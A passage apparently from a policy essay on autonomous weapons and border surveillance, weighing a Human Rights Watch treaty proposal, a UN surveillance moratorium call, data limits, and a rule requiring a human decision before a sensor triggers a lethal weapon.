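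Since before the conference, Human Rights Watch has argued for a treaty that covers policing as well as war. Some governments may resist because arms-control diplomats have little experience of police work and human rights law already restricts lethal force. That law clearly forbids a gun that shoots harmless people, but it is enforced mainly through courts, after someone has died. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would stop a border agency from buying such a gun.

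None of these proposals would regulate an unarmed surveillance tower or a camera drone. In 2020 Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's special rapporteur on racism, called for a moratorium on surveillance technology until states had adequate human rights safeguards. At borders, a moratorium would stop agencies from storing the movements of whole communities, but it could also halt the purchase of cameras that help rescuers find people in the desert. Limits on how long agencies keep data and whom they share it with would address the problem better.

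A treaty on autonomous weapons could still address the connection between a surveillance tower and a weapon. States could agree that, in peacetime, a sensor that detects a person may not trigger a lethal weapon without a human decision, regardless of which countries own the sensor and the weapon. NATO's eastern members could adopt such a rule among themselves without waiting for the Geneva negotiations, and Russia could not veto it.
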